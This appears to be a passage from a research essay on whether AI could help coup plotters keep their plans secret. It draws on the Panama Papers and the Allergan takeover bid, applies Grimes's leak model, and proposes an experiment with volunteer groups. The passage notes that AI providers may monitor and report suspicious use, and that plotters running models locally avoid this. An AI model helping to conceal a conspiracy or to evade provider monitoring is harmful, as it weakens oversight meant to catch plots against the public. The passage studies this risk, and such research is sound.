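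Before the project, almost half of the surveyed journalists had never used PGP, an awkward program for encrypting email. Yet 63% rated the security requirements as easy to follow. McGregor and colleagues think the journalists accepted the requirements partly because they needed the websites to do their work and feared being left out of future projects. The survey may make the system look better than it was, since ICIJ ran it after the project had succeeded and two-thirds of the journalists didn't take part. ICIJ also began requiring a PGP key for access only after publication, by the summer of 2016.

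Some journalists guarded secrecy much more carefully than others. ICIJ's *Cracking the veil of secrecy* describes how Jóhannes Kristjánsson left Iceland's public broadcaster to investigate the prime minister and covered the windows of his home with black plastic. In India, Ritu Sarin printed so many documents that they spilled out of their folders, although the secrecy rules discouraged printing.

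### How the secret came out

No insider is known to have exposed the project before publication, though McGregor and colleagues can't rule out a breach that nobody noticed. ICIJ once detected strange requests to its systems from a partner's computer. The requests stopped when the partner changed machines, and ICIJ never learned the cause.

The project became visible mainly because reporters had to ask their subjects for comment. According to ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*, reporters' calls began pouring into Mossack Fonseca in early March 2016, and on March 9 the firm discovered that someone had copied its data. Its lawyer asked Panama's attorney general to question foreign journalists in the country and keep them in their hotel until they explained how they had obtained the documents, but the attempt failed. MaltaToday's *Mossack Fonseca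 warns customers of unauthorised 'Panamaleaks' data breach* reports that the firm later warned its customers to expect a "Panama leaks" story within days.

Some of the offshore companies became public before the project did. The Malta Independent (2016) reports that on February 22 one of its columnists revealed the Panama companies of a Maltese minister and the prime minister's chief of staff. On March 15 the wife of Iceland's prime minister disclosed her offshore company on Facebook, according to ICIJ.

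ICIJ sent its questions to Vladimir Putin only a week before publication because its partners in Russia feared for their safety. The Kremlin responded by telling the press that Western journalists were preparing an attack on Russia. The Moscow Times' *The Offshore Plot* dates this statement to six days before the first story, and ICIJ considers it the first public mention of the investigation.

The group kept its project secret for about a year while its subjects had no particular reason to look for it, but word began to get out within weeks of reporters approaching those subjects. Coup plotters face the same problem when they approach a colonel who may refuse. An experiment that ended before anyone had to contact an outsider would understate how hard it is to keep such an operation secret.

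The reporters also faced a weaker opponent than coup plotters would, since the plotters' main opponent is the government. ICIJ left governments off its list of likely attackers because they stood to recover lost taxes, and partly for that reason it felt able to store the files with Amazon.

### The bid for Allergan

A hostile takeover has a more determined opponent, because the target's managers may lose their jobs. In 2014 the drug company Valeant and the hedge fund Pershing Square tried to buy Allergan, the maker of Botox, against the wishes of its board. Pershing Square began building a stake in February, largely through options, which are contracts giving the right to buy shares later. US law then gave investors ten days to disclose a stake of more than 5%. Pershing Square used those days to reach 9.7%, and Valeant announced a bid of about $46 billion on April 22.

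The partners kept the bid secret until the last days, but Allergan's share price rose by about a fifth in the week and a half before the announcement. A large purchase can attract attention even if no insider talks. A plotter who bought vehicles or fuel would have the same problem, even if AI replaced the purchasing clerks.

Allergan responded with a "poison pill", a rule that would have made it extremely expensive for a hostile buyer to own 10% or more of the company. Allergan also publicly attacked Valeant's business model and sued both partners for insider trading. In November it agreed to sell itself to Actavis for about $66 billion. Valeant and Pershing Square later paid $290 million to settle claims by investors who had sold their shares while the bid was secret.

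It is hard to estimate how many people AI might have replaced, because takeover announcements list advisory firms but not the individuals involved. Allergan named two investment banks and three law firms, and Valeant used two banks and several law firms. If each firm assigned ten people, Allergan would have had 50 outside advisers. AI could do much of their drafting and analysis, but it couldn't replace the reputation of a bank that tells shareholders a price is unfair.

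A hostile takeover is a better proxy than an election campaign for testing planning against an opponent who can sue, change the rules and find allies. Once the bid is public, shareholders try to guess what other shareholders will do, somewhat as soldiers do in a coup. But a shareholder who backs the losing side risks only money, and courts supervise the contest.

### Headcount and the chance of a leak

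Neither example shows how much safer a secret becomes when fewer people know it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple model to show why huge scientific hoaxes are implausible. The probability that insiders expose a secret within *t* years is

$$L(t)=1-e^{-t\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]}$$

*N* is the number of insiders, and *p* is the probability that each insider exposes the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of them does so that year.

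Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, PRISM, gave 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gave 4.20 in a million, and a scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI gave 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest value because it was the most favourable to conspirators. The table shows how much the choice matters over five years.

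| Insiders | Chance of exposure, *p* = 4.09 in a million | Chance of exposure, *p* = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

The most obvious weakness is that the sample of three can include only secrets that came out, which probably makes the estimates of *p* too high. Grimes acknowledges this but expects his high headcounts, which lower *p*, to outweigh it. For example, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as PRISM insiders. If only 1,000 of them knew, *p* would be 30 times higher. Three cases are too few to show which error is larger.

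In the model, any leak also ends the secrecy. Yet the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to superiors about bad forensic work, and the scandal became public only years later. A regime that controls the press could survive many such leaks. Insiders also may not act independently, since one person's confession can lead the police to everyone else.

The formula is inaccurate for very large groups. The expression in brackets can't exceed 1, so the chance of exposure in the first year can't exceed 63%, however many insiders there are. For the 411,000 people Grimes assumes a faked moon landing would have needed, the formula gives 56% in the first year, while directly calculating the chance that at least one of them talks gives 81%. The two methods nearly agree for groups of a few hundred.

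The 2016 version has another flaw. When insiders die or leave, the calculated chance that a secret has already come out can fall over time, which is impossible. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this by adding up the risk over the whole period.

For the Panama Papers, the model gives a 0.15% to 8% chance that one of 376 journalists would have exposed the project within a year. At either estimate, the project would probably have stayed secret, so its success is weak evidence that its strict rules were necessary. The case is also a poor test of the model, because Grimes considers only leaks by insiders, and this secret came out when reporters contacted outsiders.

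### Replacing insiders with AI

Only people who know enough to reveal a secret count as insiders. Mossack Fonseca's files listed a woman from a poor neighbourhood near Panama City as a director of thousands of companies. When Obermaier reached her by phone, she said she didn't know what the companies did or who owned them. If AI replaced helpers like her, the operation would have fewer people who could refuse to cooperate, but its secret would be little safer.

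The Panama Papers reporters, by contrast, could search nearly everything. At one minute per document, reading the files would have taken about 192,000 hours, or a year's work for 96 people. AI could do much of that reading now. But ICIJ chose reporters partly for their local knowledge. Kristjánsson, for example, went through thousands of Icelandic bankruptcy records. ICIJ also needed many newsrooms to publish the stories, so AI would have replaced a smaller share of the partners than of the reading hours.

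AI also creates new ways for a secret to come out. A company that provides an AI system may monitor customers' use and report a suspicious account. The system may also log every request, and one copy of the logs could reveal a whole plan, while a human helper might know only part of it. Mossack Fonseca protected its clients' secrets for decades until one leak exposed thousands of them at once. Plotters who run a model on their own computers avoid the provider's monitoring, but they still have to protect the machines and trust whoever maintains them.

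Suppose AI reduces the number of insiders from 1,000 to 50. With the higher value of *p*, the chance of exposure over five years falls from 66% to 6%. If the AI adds a separate 10% risk of exposure each year, the five-year chance rises to 44%, which is still lower than with 1,000 people. AI would make the secret less safe only if this added risk were more than about 18.5% a year.

With the lower value of *p*, the 1,000 people would have only a 2% chance of exposing the secret in five years. An added risk of 0.4% a year from AI would then cancel the benefit. Whether AI makes a conspiracy safer therefore depends on how often people leak, and Grimes's estimates of that rate differ by a factor of 60.

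### Keeping a harmless secret

An experiment could measure leaks directly by having groups of volunteers prepare a museum exhibition from 10,000 old shipping records and keep its subject secret for 60 days. Twenty groups of five people would work without AI, 20 groups of five with AI, and 20 groups of 50 without AI. Every member would know the subject.

If nobody tried to find out the secrets, there would be almost no leaks to measure. Even with the higher value of *p*, a group of 50 would have only a 0.2% chance of a leak in two months. The experimenter would therefore hire investigators and give them a list of 3,000 people who had agreed to be approached, including all 1,200 members. The investigators could search public posts, ask questions and offer money for a secret, but not hack or threaten anyone. If a group's secret lasted, each member would receive the same bonus whatever the group's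 size, because splitting a fixed prize would give people in large groups less reason to stay silent.

Halfway through, each group would have to ask an outsider to lend an object for the exhibition, which would recreate the moment when the Panama Papers began to come out. The results might look like this:

| Group | Secrets exposed | Records sorted correctly per group |
|---|---|---|
| Five people without AI | 1 of 20 | 2,000 |
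| Five people with AI | 2 of 20 | 9,000 |
| Fifty people without AI | 10 of 20 | 10,000 |

With these invented numbers, the small teams with AI do 90% as much work as the large groups, and investigators expose a fifth as many of their secrets. Chance alone would produce a difference in exposures that large only about 1% of the time. The experimenter has to report the work and the exposures together, because a group that does nothing can easily keep a secret.

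The difference between one exposed secret and two is too small to show whether AI adds a risk of its own. To test that, a second AI system could act as the provider's monitor, reading requests from these teams and from teams with nothing to hide and flagging the ones that seemed secretive. The experimenter would count how many secrets it found and how many innocent teams it flagged. In some groups, the investigators could also receive the AI system's logs on day 40, as if the police had seized them.

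### Fear and conscience

If their secret came out, members of these groups would lose a bonus and most reporters would lose a story. Some Panama Papers reporters risked much more. In ICIJ's *Global headlines and a public reckoning*, Moussa Aksar of Niger recalls threatening calls after publication, and Finland's tax authority threatened to raid reporters' homes. Obermaier and Obermayer moved their Russia correspondent's family to safety. But everyone involved in a failed coup can face prison or death.

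Fear of prison could make leaks either rarer or more common. Plotters have a strong reason to stay silent, but once they suspect the police are close, they also have a reason to confess first in return for a lighter sentence. Investigators in an experiment can offer a similar reward for talking, but they cannot recreate the fear of prison.

Conscience has a clearer effect. The reporters believed in their work and wanted to publish it, so few had any moral reason to betray it. But some people asked to help with a coup would be horrified. Newsroom projects therefore probably understate what a plotter would gain by replacing helpers with AI, as does the task of compiling files on volunteers.

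An experimenter could reproduce a little of this conflict by telling half of the groups that a charity will receive $1,000 less if they keep their secret. If those groups leaked more often, especially the large ones, that would support the idea that conscience limits the size of a conspiracy.

The AI provider's role biases the result in the other direction. A provider has no reason to report a newspaper or a museum, but it might report a coup plot, so experiments with lawful projects make using AI look less risky to secrecy than it would be for plotters.

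Both errors matter less for an executive coup, because much of it happens in public and its leader may already control the police who would investigate a leak.
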